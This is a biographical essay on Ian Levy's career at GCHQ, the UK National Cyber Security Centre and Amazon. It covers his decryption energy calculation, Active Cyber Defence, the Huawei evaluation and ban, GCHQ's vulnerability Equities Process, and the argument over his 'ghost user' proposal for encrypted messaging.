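# Ian Levy: his career at GCHQ, the UK National Cyber Security Centre and Amazon

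## From Warwick to GCHQ, 2000 to 2016

Ian Levy is a British computer scientist who spent more than two decades at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the UK agency for signals intelligence and the security of government communications. In October 2016 he became the first Technical Director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises and defends the public and private sectors. Since 2023 he has worked for Amazon as a vice president and distinguished engineer in security. Levy argued for his views in public, which technical officials in intelligence agencies rarely do. The Record, in *What’s next for NCSC’s Ian Levy?* (2022), credited him with a large part in securing the British government's websites and communications, and said he took the lead in explaining the country's cyber security worries, from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei to the Russian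 antivirus company Kaspersky. He also made a much-disputed proposal to let authorities with legal permission read encrypted messages.

### What GCHQ does

GCHQ gathers intelligence by intercepting and decoding other people's communications, and it protects the British state's own communications from anyone trying to do the same. Both jobs require largely the same skills, since a person who can find the weak point in a cipher can also judge whether a cipher is safe to use. But their aims can conflict. If GCHQ finds a flaw in a popular phone, its intelligence officers can use the flaw to get into a target's handset until the manufacturer fixes it. Until then, everyone else who owns the same phone is exposed too.

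Intelligence work had more prestige within GCHQ than security work, as Robert Hannigan (2019) described in *Organising a Government for Cyber*. Hannigan was director of GCHQ when it set up the NCSC, so he had a stake in the account he gave. Security work belonged to an arm of GCHQ called the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), which set cryptographic standards and was responsible for protecting the government's non-military networks. Its powers were limited, and Hannigan compared it to a consultant whose advice departments took with varying enthusiasm. Many GCHQ staff outside a core of specialists saw a posting to CESG as a step backwards or down.

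This was despite a distinguished technical history. Hannigan traced GCHQ's expertise in security from 1919 through the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park to the work of James Ellis and colleagues in the 1960s on public key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. He said his two predecessors as director, David Pepper and Iain Lobban, had done a great deal between 2003 and 2014 to rebalance the agency towards security. Those years cover most of Levy's career before the NCSC, and the only posts listed for him in public sources are on the security side.

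### Recruitment and early career

Levy described his route into GCHQ in an interview that Will Dunn (2019) published as *GCHQ’s real agent “Q”*. He said he had been "breaking computers" since 1981, when his parents bought him a Sinclair ZX81, an early British home computer. About ten years later he completed a mathematics degree at the University of Warwick. He then did a PhD and postdoctoral research in computer science there, after which he had to choose between an academic career and what he called a real job. He saw the civil service as halfway between the two.

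Levy sat a mathematics test to get into GCHQ. Candidates had three hours, and one correct answer was enough to earn an interview. Every problem contained a trick, and spotting it could cut the time needed from perhaps an hour to five minutes. Levy told Dunn that GCHQ wanted to know "can you be a devious little sod?", and he believed the examiners cared about how a candidate reached the answer.

He described security work in much the same terms. He defined a vulnerability as a mistake that nobody has exposed yet. To look for one, an analyst treats a piece of software as a set of rules and asks whether the rules are complete, whether they are consistent, and whether there is a way through them. Mathematicians ask the first two questions about any formal system, and the recruitment test was meant to find people who ask the third.

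Levy joined GCHQ in 2000, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC's Levy steps down after 20-year intelligence career*. That date fits Dunn's interview of September 2019, in which Dunn put Levy's service at almost 19 years.

Most of the following decade and a half is not on the public record. The Record mentioned "numerous roles" at GCHQ without naming any of them. Levy told Dunn that GCHQ began looking at Huawei equipment in 2003, but did not say whether he took part at the time. The one clear marker is his appointment as an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in 2010, listed in *Dr Ian Levy*, a biography from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. The biography does not specify the work that earned the award, but the award suggests that somebody senior valued what he was doing by his tenth year.

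Of the posts he held before the NCSC, public sources name only the last. In March 2016 the UK government gave his title as Technical Director of Cyber Security at GCHQ. *Ian Levy*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives it as Technical Director of Cyber Security and Resilience, which is almost certainly the same job. It is unclear when he started, but he was speaking in public as a GCHQ technical director by mid-2015.

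By then the security side of the agency was growing quickly. In 2010 the coalition government launched a £650 million National Cyber Security Programme, at a time of severe cuts elsewhere, and nearly 60% of the spending went to GCHQ. The work that followed included early experiments with British telecommunications companies in blocking attacks automatically. This thinking led to Active Cyber Defence, a set of free and largely automated services meant to reduce common attacks across the whole country. Hannigan said that Levy devised the programme, which is the most specific credit anyone has given him for work done before October 2016.

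### The decryption calculation of 2015

Levy's best-documented public appearance from these years is his talk at a BT event on digital security in London. It came two years after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents about surveillance by GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). Levy said the laws of physics prevented the agencies from decrypting internet traffic in bulk, which many people had concluded they could do. The details come from a news report that blogs reposted, one of them on 3 July 2015, under the title *Let's get real about decryption, says GCHQ tech director* (2015).

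His example was one web session protected by SSL, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, with a key 1,024 bits long. He put the best estimate of the work needed to break it at 2^80 operations, or about 1.2 million billion billion. The best processor available, he went on, used 10 nanojoules (ten billionths of a joule) for each instruction. The sum runs as follows, given that one terawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^15 joules:

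- 2^80 operations ≈ 1.21 × 10^24 operations
- 1.21 × 10^24 operations × 10^-8 joules each = 1.21 × 10^16 joules
- 1.21 × 10^16 joules ÷ 3.6 × 10^15 ≈ 3.4 terawatt-hours

The energy figure is right, but the comparison that went with it is wrong, at least as reported. According to *Let’s get real about decryption, says GCHQ tech director*, Levy described the result as 3.4 terawatt-hours "per 50 minutes" and equated this with the entire power generating capacity of the UK. The UK government's official statistics, *DUKES 2015*, put total capacity in 2014 at 84,987 megawatts. At full capacity, the country's power stations would have produced about 0.07 terawatt-hours in 50 minutes. The figure of 3.4 terawatt-hours is nearly 50 times that, and they would have needed about 40 hours to produce it.

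Levy may have said, or meant to say, 50 hours. Spread over that time, 3.4 terawatt-hours comes to about 68 gigawatts, four-fifths of national capacity, which would make the comparison a fair approximation. The reposted report does not show whether the error was his, the reporter's or a copyist's. It does not weaken his argument, because finishing the job in 50 minutes would take far more power than he claimed.

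The UK generated 339 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2014, so breaking one session by this method would have used about 1% of that year's total. A determined state could conceivably use that much electricity once, for a valuable enough target, but not for millions of sessions a day, which is the mass decryption Levy was arguing against. His energy figure is open to challenge, because purpose-built chips can repeat a fixed calculation with much less energy than a general-purpose processor. Still, even a thousandfold improvement would leave the bulk decryption of separately protected sessions far out of reach.

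The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that an attacker has to do all the work again to break each connection. Much of that work goes into recovering a key or solving a mathematical problem that other connections may share. In 2015 many websites still used one long-lived key to protect all their sessions, and anyone who recovered that key could read whatever traffic they had stored. Many servers also relied on the same few 1,024-bit prime numbers for Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret. An attacker who did one enormous calculation for one of those primes could then break individual connections that depended on it with fairly little extra computation.

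Researchers had published a paper on this possibility in May 2015, before the report of Levy's talk appeared. In October, The Register (2015) called their theory a detailed and credible explanation of how the NSA might be breaking encrypted traffic. It added that the Snowden documents had shown the NSA intercepting and decrypting traffic from virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies use to connect staff and offices. This doesn't prove that GCHQ could do the same, but it means Levy's calculation rules out mass decryption only if every session has to be broken from scratch.

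Levy, whose job was to get people to protect themselves, had a practical reason for making the case. He said speculation about the agencies' powers had persuaded people that good encryption did not work, which "drives weird behaviour and undermines trust in technology". He also spoke for the intelligence side. British law already allowed the authorities to order a suspect to make an encrypted device readable or face prison. But the agencies were struggling, he said, with encrypted internet messaging and calling services, whose providers were "behaving like nation states" in protecting their users.

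He then defended the government's planned Investigatory Powers Bill, which he presented as being about metadata (records of who connected to what, when and where) rather than content. His example was a child whom an abuser had groomed online. Police could ask mobile companies which phones were near the place where the abuser picked her up, and which of those had connected to Facebook at the same time as hers, narrowing the suspects from the whole country to a handful. The example makes a clear case for access to metadata, but his description of the bill turned out to be too narrow, because the draft that ministers published that November also covered intercepting content and hacking devices.

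In the talk, Levy also gave an early version of the thinking behind Active Cyber Defence. He said most attacks were "mass, untargeted stuff" and sometimes trivial to defend against. Companies that had lost data liked to call the attack unprecedented and sophisticated, he said, but it had often begun with a kind of deceptive email that attackers had been using for 20 years. He had little sympathy for an organisation whose systems were so badly designed that one employee's click could give away the entire credit card database.

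### The decision to create the NCSC

Four months later, on 17 November 2015, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Osborne (2015), announced in his *Chancellor's speech to GCHQ on cyber security* that the government would set up a single National Cyber Centre in 2016, reporting to the director of GCHQ. The centre was part of a plan to spend £1.9 billion over five years. Osborne said GCHQ had dealt with about 100 national cyber security incidents a month in the summer of 2014 and 200 a month a year later. He also complained of an "alphabet soup" of agencies. Hannigan counted some 15 government departments, agencies and police bodies that saw themselves as having a key role in the field. Very few of the people giving advice had deep technical skills. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, had told both Hannigan and Osborne that the banks did not know whom to listen to.

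A second reason had more to do with Levy's work. Surveys kept finding that the policy of encouraging companies and individuals to protect themselves had brought real improvement, which then levelled off. Hannigan concluded that a model that relied on everyone doing the right thing was bound to fail, and that government would have to take on some of the burden. Active Cyber Defence was the practical answer, and one of the functions he and his colleagues proposed for a national centre in 2014 and 2015.

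The centre might not have gone inside a secret agency. Many departments preferred to share a building under a coordinating body, as Australia was doing, because each would have kept control of its own staff. Some people worried that industry would be reluctant to work with GCHQ after the Snowden disclosures. Even CESG was unsure whether it wanted responsibility for the whole country. But GCHQ had the experts and the secret data, and foreign intelligence partners could share material with it more easily than with a new civil service body. Hannigan thought the turning point came when Andrew Parker, the head of the domestic security service MI5, agreed to hand over his own cyber specialists.

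The NCSC brought four existing bodies together. Its *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online* lists them as CESG, the cyber staff of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (Parker's contribution), the national computer emergency response team CERT-UK, and the Centre for Cyber Assessment, which judged the seriousness of threats for ministers. The NCSC would give advice, share information about threats, manage major incidents and run the technical defences. Its founders rejected suggestions that it also act as a regulator because they feared companies would stop telling it about their problems. The police worked closely with the centre but stayed outside its command because British law enforcement is independent of government.

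Sources disagree about when Levy joined the National Cyber Security Centre. RUSI's biography says he became its founding Technical Director in 2015, but that was the year of the decision, not of his appointment. *New National Cyber Security Centre set to bring UK expertise together*, a UK government press release of 18 March 2016, made the centre's name and Levy's role public. It named Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's director general for cyber security, as head of the centre and said that Levy "will join" as Technical Director. IAPP says he took up the post on 3 October 2016, and Hill (2016), in *National Cyber Security Centre open for business*, reported on 4 October that the centre was starting work that week. Levy may well have known in 2015 that he would get the job, but he cannot have held it before the centre existed.

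Levy's whole career at GCHQ lasted 22 or 23 years. Computer Weekly counted 22 years from 2000 to October 2022, when he announced his departure, and RUSI's figure of 23 fits if he stayed into 2023. One trade report credits him with 23 years at the NCSC alone, which is impossible because the centre was six years old when he made the announcement.

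## Technical Director of the National Cyber Security Centre, 2016 to 2022

Ciaran Martin ran the NCSC as chief executive until 2020. Levy was responsible for the technical side, which covered the centre's assessments of technologies, the things it built and the advice it gave others. He devised its main defensive programme, explained its position on Huawei, and publicly described how GCHQ handles the software flaws it finds. Martin later described himself as only Levy's "nominal boss", and The Record reported that numerous people would share Levy's portfolio after he left.

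### How Active Cyber Defence works

Levy published his plan for Active Cyber Defence on 1 November 2016, a month after the centre opened. Companies often complained that governments told them to do more about security without understanding the cost. In *Active Cyber Defence*, Levy (2016) proposed that the government act as a "guinea pig" and prove each measure on its own systems before asking anyone else to adopt it. The programme was meant to stop enough routine attacks to let skilled defenders focus on the rest. He didn't expect it to stop carefully targeted attacks, at least at first.

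He also wanted to stop blaming users. The standard advice was not to open an attachment or click a link unless you trusted the email. Levy called this "dumb" because most people can't tell whether an email is genuine. The services he proposed were meant to make that decision before the user had to.

A criminal can send a taxpayer an email promising a refund and put an address at the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), in the "From" line, because email was designed to let senders write any address there. Two standards, SPF and DKIM, help to expose the forgery. Under SPF, the owner of a domain such as hmrc.gov.uk publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under DKIM, the owner's servers add a digital signature that the recipient's email provider can check. A later standard, DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), ties these checks to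 the address the reader sees. A message has to pass at least one of them for that address's domain, and the domain's owner publishes an instruction to deliver messages that fail, put them in the spam folder, or reject them.

The forged refund email fails both checks. If HMRC's instruction is to reject such emails, the taxpayer never sees the message, and HMRC gets a report of the attempt. HMRC tried this with the NCSC's help in 2016, and the trial caught 300 million fake emails that year, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Active cyber defence for the UK* (2018). Levy thought the hard part for most organisations would be making sense of the failure reports, so the centre built the Mail Check service to process them for the whole public sector.

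A criminal can get round DMARC by registering a lookalike domain, such as hmrc-tax-claim.co.uk, and setting up valid records for it. The email then passes every check and arrives with a link to a fake refund form. Netcraft, a British company, runs the NCSC's Takedown Service, which searches for such pages and asks the companies that host them to remove them. In 2019 half the government-themed phishing campaigns on Microsoft's servers were gone within about an hour, but at GoDaddy, the largest host of such campaigns, it took 29 hours for half to be removed. Netcraft's findings also feed the block lists that web browsers use to warn people about dangerous pages.

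The taxpayer might click the link before the page is taken down. Her computer then has to look up the domain name to find the site's numerical address. If she is at work in a council office, the lookup goes through Protective DNS, a service the NCSC set up with Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry. If the name is on a list of known threats, the service doesn't return the address and the page doesn't load. At home she has only the protection her internet provider offers. Levy hoped providers would filter by default, and in 2019 he told Dunn that BT was stopping 135 million connections to malicious software a month for its customers.

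The filtering plan drew accusations of censorship. Levy replied that nobody, "not even me", was daft enough to suggest that GCHQ should run the whole country's domain-name lookups. He added that a filter with an easy opt-out would make a useless censorship tool, because the people a censor wanted to block would opt out. This is a good answer as long as the opt-out stays easy and the list covers only security threats, but a later government could change either.

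Web Check addressed an earlier stage of phishing, the break-ins that let criminals put fake pages on other people's websites. Over 61% of the phishing attacks found on UK servers in 2019 used hacked sites. Web Check scanned public sector websites for known weaknesses and sent the owners a plain-English list of fixes. It did not help the small businesses whose sites criminals also used.

### What the yearly figures show

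Levy wanted to "bring some science to cyber security" and promised to publish data. UKAuthority's *NCSC claims big drop in government email scams* names him as author of the first yearly report, and Computer Weekly names him as author of the second. By the third, the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2019, each service team was writing its own section. Those teams, their contractors and the participating departments produced the results.

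| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC's rank among the world's most phished brands | 16th (2016) | 146th (end of 2018) |
| UK share of the world's phishing attacks, by where they were hosted | 5.3% (2016) | 2% (2018) |
| Malicious web addresses removed in the year | 192,256 (2018) | 217,173 (2019) |
| Median time a government-themed phishing campaign stayed up | 12.7 hours (2018) | 14.7 hours (2019) |
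| Monitored domains telling providers to quarantine or reject forged email | 700, or 10% (start of 2019) | 1,246, or 18% (end of 2019) |

Levy liked to quote the HMRC figure. He gave it to Dunn in September 2019 as a ranking from "a couple of weeks ago", although Computer Weekly's account of the second yearly report dates it to the end of 2018. The number of attacks using HMRC's name also fell, so its lower ranking was not simply due to criminals attacking other brands more. DIGIT reported 2,466 such phishing campaigns in 2017 and 1,332 in 2018, and the NCSC counted 1,277 in 2019.

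The fall did not last. Government-themed phishing more than doubled in 2020, and HMRC was again the largest target, according to *Report shows surge in government themed phishing* (Say, 2021). The NCSC's *ACD The Fifth Year Summary of Key Findings* reported 2,592 HMRC campaigns in 2021, slightly more than in 2017. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, because in 2020 the NCSC gave the public an address for forwarding suspicious emails. Since the counts depend so much on the effort put into detection, it is hard to tell whether attacks had returned to their old level.

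The UK's falling share of world phishing is even weaker evidence. The NCSC acknowledged that the number of campaigns hosted in the country had stayed roughly the same since 2016, and that the share fell because phishing grew elsewhere.

The figures also don't show how much of any change was due to the programme. HMRC had its own countermeasures, and there was no similar tax authority without the services to compare it with. Criminals may also have switched to brands that were easier to impersonate. In 2019 TV Licensing overtook HMRC as the government brand with the most phishing campaigns. The best evidence of an effect comes from the vehicle licensing agency, DVLA. It tightened its controls on email and text messages in 2019, and campaigns using its name fell significantly in the middle of that year. The timing is consistent with an effect, but this is a single case. None of these figures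 measures how many people were deceived or how much money they lost, and the NCSC warned that either a rise or a fall in the same statistic could be a sign of success. Levy said on leaving that the programme treated symptoms.

The NCSC has since narrowed the programme. According to its *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, it will run only services the market cannot provide, and will try to hand most of its successful new services to others within three years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025) reported that both tools would close by 31 March 2026. The closure plan did not include the other two original services, Takedown and Protective DNS.

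### Huawei and binary equivalence

Huawei posed a different problem, because British telecoms companies had chosen to install its equipment and wanted to keep using it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury inspected the equipment. Huawei owned the centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The Oversight Board, led by the NCSC's chief executive, supervised the centre's work for the government.

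HCSEC's inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write. But a phone mast or a network switch runs binary code, which software tools build from the source code. If the binary in the network had been built from different source code, reading the version in Banbury would not show what the equipment was running. The inspectors tried to establish "binary equivalence" by building the source code themselves and comparing the result with the software in the equipment. Levy told Dunn that if the two matched, they "do the same thing and nothing more".

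The test works only if the same source produces the same binary every time. Small differences are common in any software, because the tools may record the time of the build or the names of folders on the engineer's computer. Huawei's case was much worse. Levy said its process was "so arcane and complex" that the company itself could not build the same output twice. Huawei had 85,000 engineers and often tailored products to individual customers. When HCSEC's version differed from the one in the network, the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had found a hidden function or an accidental difference from the build.

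Dunn asked whether this meant the equipment contained spyware. "No, no," Levy replied. "It's just terrible engineering." The board's report of March 2019 supported him. The board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, as Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) noted. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* also reported that Huawei had too little control over other companies' security-critical software in its products. A spy agency wanting a secret way in would have little reason to make the whole product shoddy, since its rivals could exploit the flaws too.

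That reasoning makes sabotage an unlikely explanation for the general mess, but it doesn't rule out one deliberate flaw hidden among thousands of accidental ones, and Levy didn't claim it did. He said HCSEC had about 20 technical experts and that a single Huawei product could contain 300 million lines of code. At one line a second, eight hours a day, each expert would need more than 500 working days to read an equal share. "I'm not going to guarantee you anything," he told Dunn. Two years later the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on binary equivalence during 2020, but no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected.

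Levy still rated Huawei riskier than its competitors because GCHQ had always assumed that the Chinese state could compel any company in China to do anything it wanted, and he said China had since "helpfully codified that into law". But buying from other countries did not remove the danger. Hackers, "probably" Chinese, had put back doors into the code of the American manufacturer Juniper, and nobody noticed for a year. Russian military intelligence got into British network infrastructure that contained no Russian equipment, because the operators had left sensitive controls reachable from the internet. Levy's approach was to assume that every piece of equipment, whoever made it, contained the worst possible flaw, and to design the network to survive it.

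### From a cap to a ban

The government's first decision followed that reasoning. In January 2020 it classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, barred it from the sensitive core of 5G and full-fibre networks, and limited it to 35% of the outer parts that connect customers. A complete ban would have left Nokia and Ericsson as the only large suppliers of mobile network equipment in the UK, so a serious fault in either company's products could have affected much of the country.

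Many Conservative MPs wanted Huawei excluded altogether. In March 2020, 38 of them backed an amendment from Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, to remove high-risk vendors by the end of 2022, and the government won by only 24 votes. The rebels accepted, as Levy did, that Beijing could give Huawei orders. For them this was reason enough to exclude the company, because inspecting its current software could not show whether a later update would be safe. They also pointed to the United States and Australia, close intelligence partners that had already acted against Huawei. Australian officials argued that 5G would spread important functions through the whole network, so keeping a supplier out of the core would no longer contain the risk. Delay would also leave operators with more equipment to remove if ministers changed their minds.

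Levy and the rebels differed mainly over whether good design could contain the risk from a supplier that might turn hostile. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips. Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, so the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year, and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the year's decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The rebels could fairly say that an earlier ban would have avoided part of that cost, although the new US restrictions did not exist when they voted.

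Legal force came later, with the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. It gave operators a duty to protect their networks, which the regulator Ofcom enforces with fines of up to 10% of turnover. It also let ministers designate a supplier as a risk to national security and restrict its equipment. They used this power against Huawei in October 2022, sending legal directions to 35 operators. The directions gave operators until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, and kept the 2027 deadline for the rest of 5G, which is about a year away as of December 2026. After that, the directions still allow Huawei equipment in up to 35% of full-fibre access networks.

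### The Equities Process

GCHQ both gathers intelligence and protects British systems, and these jobs conflict when it finds a flaw in a product its targets use. In November 2018 the agency published its procedure for deciding whether to report such a flaw or exploit it. The procedure is called the Equities Process because GCHQ calls a flaw it knows about an "equity". The US government had published its own version a year earlier.

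The default is to tell the manufacturer about a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes a blog post in which Levy gave two grounds for exceptions. One is an overriding intelligence case for keeping the flaw secret. The other is that disclosure could make users less safe, for example if the manufacturer had no practical way to repair devices already in use and the announcement alerted criminals to the weakness.

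Decisions pass through several bodies, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog for the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers. A technical panel of experts from across the intelligence agencies examines the flaw. An Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, can bring in other departments. Above it is an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive, who makes the final decision in all but exceptional cases, which may go to the director of GCHQ and the Foreign Secretary. Levy was the process's public advocate, but Martin, as chief executive, had the final say. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* contrasted this with the American system, in which the NSA holds the key administrative role, though the difference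 is smaller than it looks because the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

GCHQ does not consider flaws shared by allies, such as the NSA, for disclosure under its normal process. Dunn raised the case of EternalBlue, an NSA tool that leaked and was then used in WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted National Health Service hospitals in 2017. Privacy campaigners said the NSA had shared it with GCHQ beforehand. Levy said that in such a case the British would "make representations" that they wanted the flaw fixed, and that disclosing an ally's secret was possible in theory, "but it would be in extremis". This is a large exception to the British default, given how closely the two agencies work together.

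How often GCHQ follows the default is hard to check. Hannigan, its former director, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, that Britain and the United States released over 90% of the flaws they found. That figure counts all flaws equally, but the agencies have most reason to keep the powerful ones. Better evidence came in 2019, when the NCSC reported the BlueKeep flaw to Microsoft. It let an attacker take complete control of many older Windows computers without a password, and Microsoft thought it serious enough to fix even in versions it no longer supported. In *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Weaver (2019) suggested that GCHQ might have found the flaw and reported it at once, used it until an adversary discovered it, or caught somebody else using it. He thought all three possibilities reflected well on the agency, but only the first would show that it had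 given up a valuable weapon for public safety.

In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, welcomed the publication of the process but objected that almost all the decision-makers came from the intelligence agencies. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure asked GCHQ to publish how many flaws it disclosed and how many it withheld, which would test whether it disclosed flaws by default without giving away any secrets.

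Levy responded to doubts about independence by saying that GCHQ had asked IPCO to oversee the process. Inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched an Equity Board meeting, although SecurityWeek had predicted that the law would prevent IPCO from taking any active part. IPCO found that GCHQ made careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it was assessing their combined risk over time. Keeping each flaw secret might be justified on its own, but all the undisclosed flaws together could leave the public badly exposed. IPCO did this work at GCHQ's invitation until 8 December 2022, when, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, regulations gave its oversight a legal basis.

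## Public speaking and the argument over encryption, 2016 to 2022

Levy became well known outside government through two talks he gave in the NCSC's first few months, at Microsoft's Future Decoded conference in 2016 and at Enigma, a security conference in the United States, in early 2017. In both, he accused security companies of frightening their customers. He later complained that people on every side of the argument over encryption were shouting slogans and ignoring the details. When he offered details himself, he made many more opponents than he had with his jokes about the security industry.

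### The case against fear

Security companies use the term "advanced persistent threat" for a skilled attacker, usually working for a state, who gets into a network and stays there. At Future Decoded, Levy said the initials should stand for "adequate pernicious toerags" ("toerag" is British slang for a contemptible person), because many attackers relied on old flaws that the victim could already have fixed, according to ITPro's *Top GCHQ director calls security industry "witchcraft"*.

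At Enigma he said companies preferred the grander description because customers who think hackers are geniuses will also think that only a specialist's product can stop them. Levy called such a product a "magic amulet" and the sales pitch "medieval witchcraft". He complained that "massively incentivised companies" were defining how the public saw the problem, according to BBC News' *Security firms 'overstate hackers' abilities to boost sales'*. His counterexample was the 2015 attack on TalkTalk, a British telecoms company. The attack used SQL injection, a technique older than the teenager suspected of using it. An attacker types database commands into a form on a badly written website, and the site carries them out.

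Levy wanted discussion of cyber security to rely on statistics instead of fear. Silicon UK reported that he mocked the claim that breaches cost the economy "27 million gazillion pounds" and asked where the evidence was. His model was public health advice, where doctors can quantify the risk of drinking and people can compare it with the risk of eating bacon sandwiches. His practical alternative to fear was Active Cyber Defence, which published its results.

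The companies pushed back but conceded a good deal. In IBTimes UK's *Are cybersecurity firms exaggerating the threat of hackers*, Philip Lieberman, chief executive of Lieberman Software, agreed that some vendors produced endless hyperbole. He said the open question was whether their products worked, not whether the threat was real. Mark James of ESET, which sells antivirus software, said that people who hear too little don't know they are at risk, while those who hear too much suspect scaremongering. Graham Cluley, a security commentator, sided with Levy and said criminals didn't need to be geniuses because victims made it too easy.

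Levy and the companies could both be right, since a crude attack can still do a lot of damage. Levy also had an interest in promoting the NCSC's advice, which he told the Enigma audience was "not completely crap". Shortly afterwards, a committee of MPs criticised the government's approach to online attacks as inconsistent and chaotic.

By 2019 Levy was using his joke more narrowly. At the Cheltenham Science Festival he applied it to the "hacker in a hoodie" and discussed attacks by Russian military intelligence separately, according to the Science Museum's *Fighting for diversity on the cyber crime front line*. That was fairer, because a foreign intelligence service can keep trying for much longer than a bored teenager.

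### Passwords and safe software

Levy accused the industry of "blaming the user for designing the system wrong". His best example was the advice to use a different, complex password for every service and to change it regularly. His team calculated that for the average person this was like memorising a new 660-digit number every month. That is equivalent to roughly 40 passwords of eight characters chosen at random from a standard keyboard, since each holds about as much information as a 16-digit number.

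People pick easy passwords because they can't memorise difficult ones. At Cheltenham, Levy described research by the NCSC and Troy Hunt, who runs a website that tells people whether their details have leaked. The research found "qwerty" on 3.8 million accounts in breached data. Levy recommended password managers, which create and remember passwords so that users have far less to memorise. He also said the biggest long-term cyber threat to the UK was a lack of diversity among its defenders, because the work needed people who thought in different ways.

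He extended the argument to software in general in *On the Need for Software Safety in a Digital World*, an essay for the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity. He argued that children had a right to safe software, similar to their right to a safe car seat. Parents can't work out how dense a seat's padding should be, so experts set a standard and the law enforces it. Levy wanted software to resist basic attacks, collect little data and give children a quick way to get help after a mistake. He did not expect the market to provide this on its own.

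### Remarks on artificial intelligence

Levy's early remarks on artificial intelligence (AI) came from the same concern about evidence. At Future Decoded he argued, in Silicon UK's paraphrase, that the country would be unable to make full use of AI and internet-connected devices until statistics replaced scaremongering. He seems to have meant that businesses couldn't judge the risks of a new technology without data. In the 5Rights essay he was more worried about the technology itself, fearing that biased algorithms might put a whole section of a generation at a disadvantage in ways nobody could yet foresee.

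Levy's colleague Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said at a London arms fair in 2019 that none of the roughly 600 incidents the centre handled each year involved AI hacking, because simpler methods still worked (Batey, *DSEI 2019*). Levy wrote about machine learning in most detail in a 2022 paper on child safety that grew out of the argument over encryption.

### The proposal to add an investigator to a chat

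End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipients read a message. If the police bring the messaging company a warrant, it has nothing readable to give them. In November 2018 Levy and Crispin Robinson, GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis (codebreaking), published an essay on the problem in Lawfare, an American website about law and national security. They wanted to discuss "exceptional access", meaning access to a particular user's data with government authorisation and the provider's help. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, set out six principles:

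1. Investigators should seek access only with a legitimate need and legal authorisation, and where it is the least intrusive way to proceed.
2. Investigative methods have to change with technology.
3. Even with a legitimate need, investigators can't expect to get everything every time.
4. Access should be targeted and should not give governments unfettered access to users' data.
5. No solution should fundamentally change the trust between a provider and its users.
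6. Transparency is essential.

The principles ruled out a master key held by governments, which Levy and his co-author called "catastrophically dumb". They also argued against relying only on hacking suspects' phones, because agencies would then have to keep a stock of undisclosed flaws.

Their own suggestion relied on how messaging apps identify the people in a conversation. When a suspect writes to a friend, the suspect's phone gets the friend's public key from the provider's server. Anyone can use that key to lock a message, but only the friend's phone can unlock it. In a group chat, the phone needs every member's key. It generally has to accept whatever keys the server sends, so the provider could add an investigator's key and let the investigator read the conversation along with everyone else. The provider would also have to suppress the alert that normally appears when somebody joins.

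Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that investigators once attached to telephone lines. It was also much the same as how many early digital telephone exchanges had carried out wiretaps, through their conference-call function. The messages would remain encrypted from end to end, with one extra "end". "You don't even have to touch the encryption," they wrote. They offered the idea "just to start discussion" and asked experts to criticise it.

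### The objections

Edward Snowden called the proposal "absolute madness" on Twitter. He wrote that every friend on a contact list would become "your friend plus a spy" and, in the tweet as iGuRu reproduced it, added: "No company-mediated identity could be trusted." This was a real technical objection, because encryption protects a conversation only if the phone encrypts it for the right people, and the proposal would have the company give the phone a false list of those people.

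In May 2019 a coalition of companies, campaign groups and security researchers set out their objections in an *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019). According to JURIST's *Technology groups condemn UK proposal to add law enforcement to encrypted chats* (2019), the letter had 47 signatories, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp. The signatories supported all six principles but argued that the hidden investigator, whom critics called a "ghost" user, would violate several of them.

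Some apps let two people compare a "safety number", a string of digits calculated from their keys, to check that nobody else is listening. A ghost would change that number, so it would work only if the app hid the change or misled the people checking. Providers would have to put the code for this into everybody's software, so one programming mistake could expose every user. The cryptographer Matthew Green had explained why in *On ghost users and messaging backdoors* (Cryptography Engineering, 2018). A company that could reliably send altered software only to criminals would not need a ghost, because it could send them an app that copied their messages.

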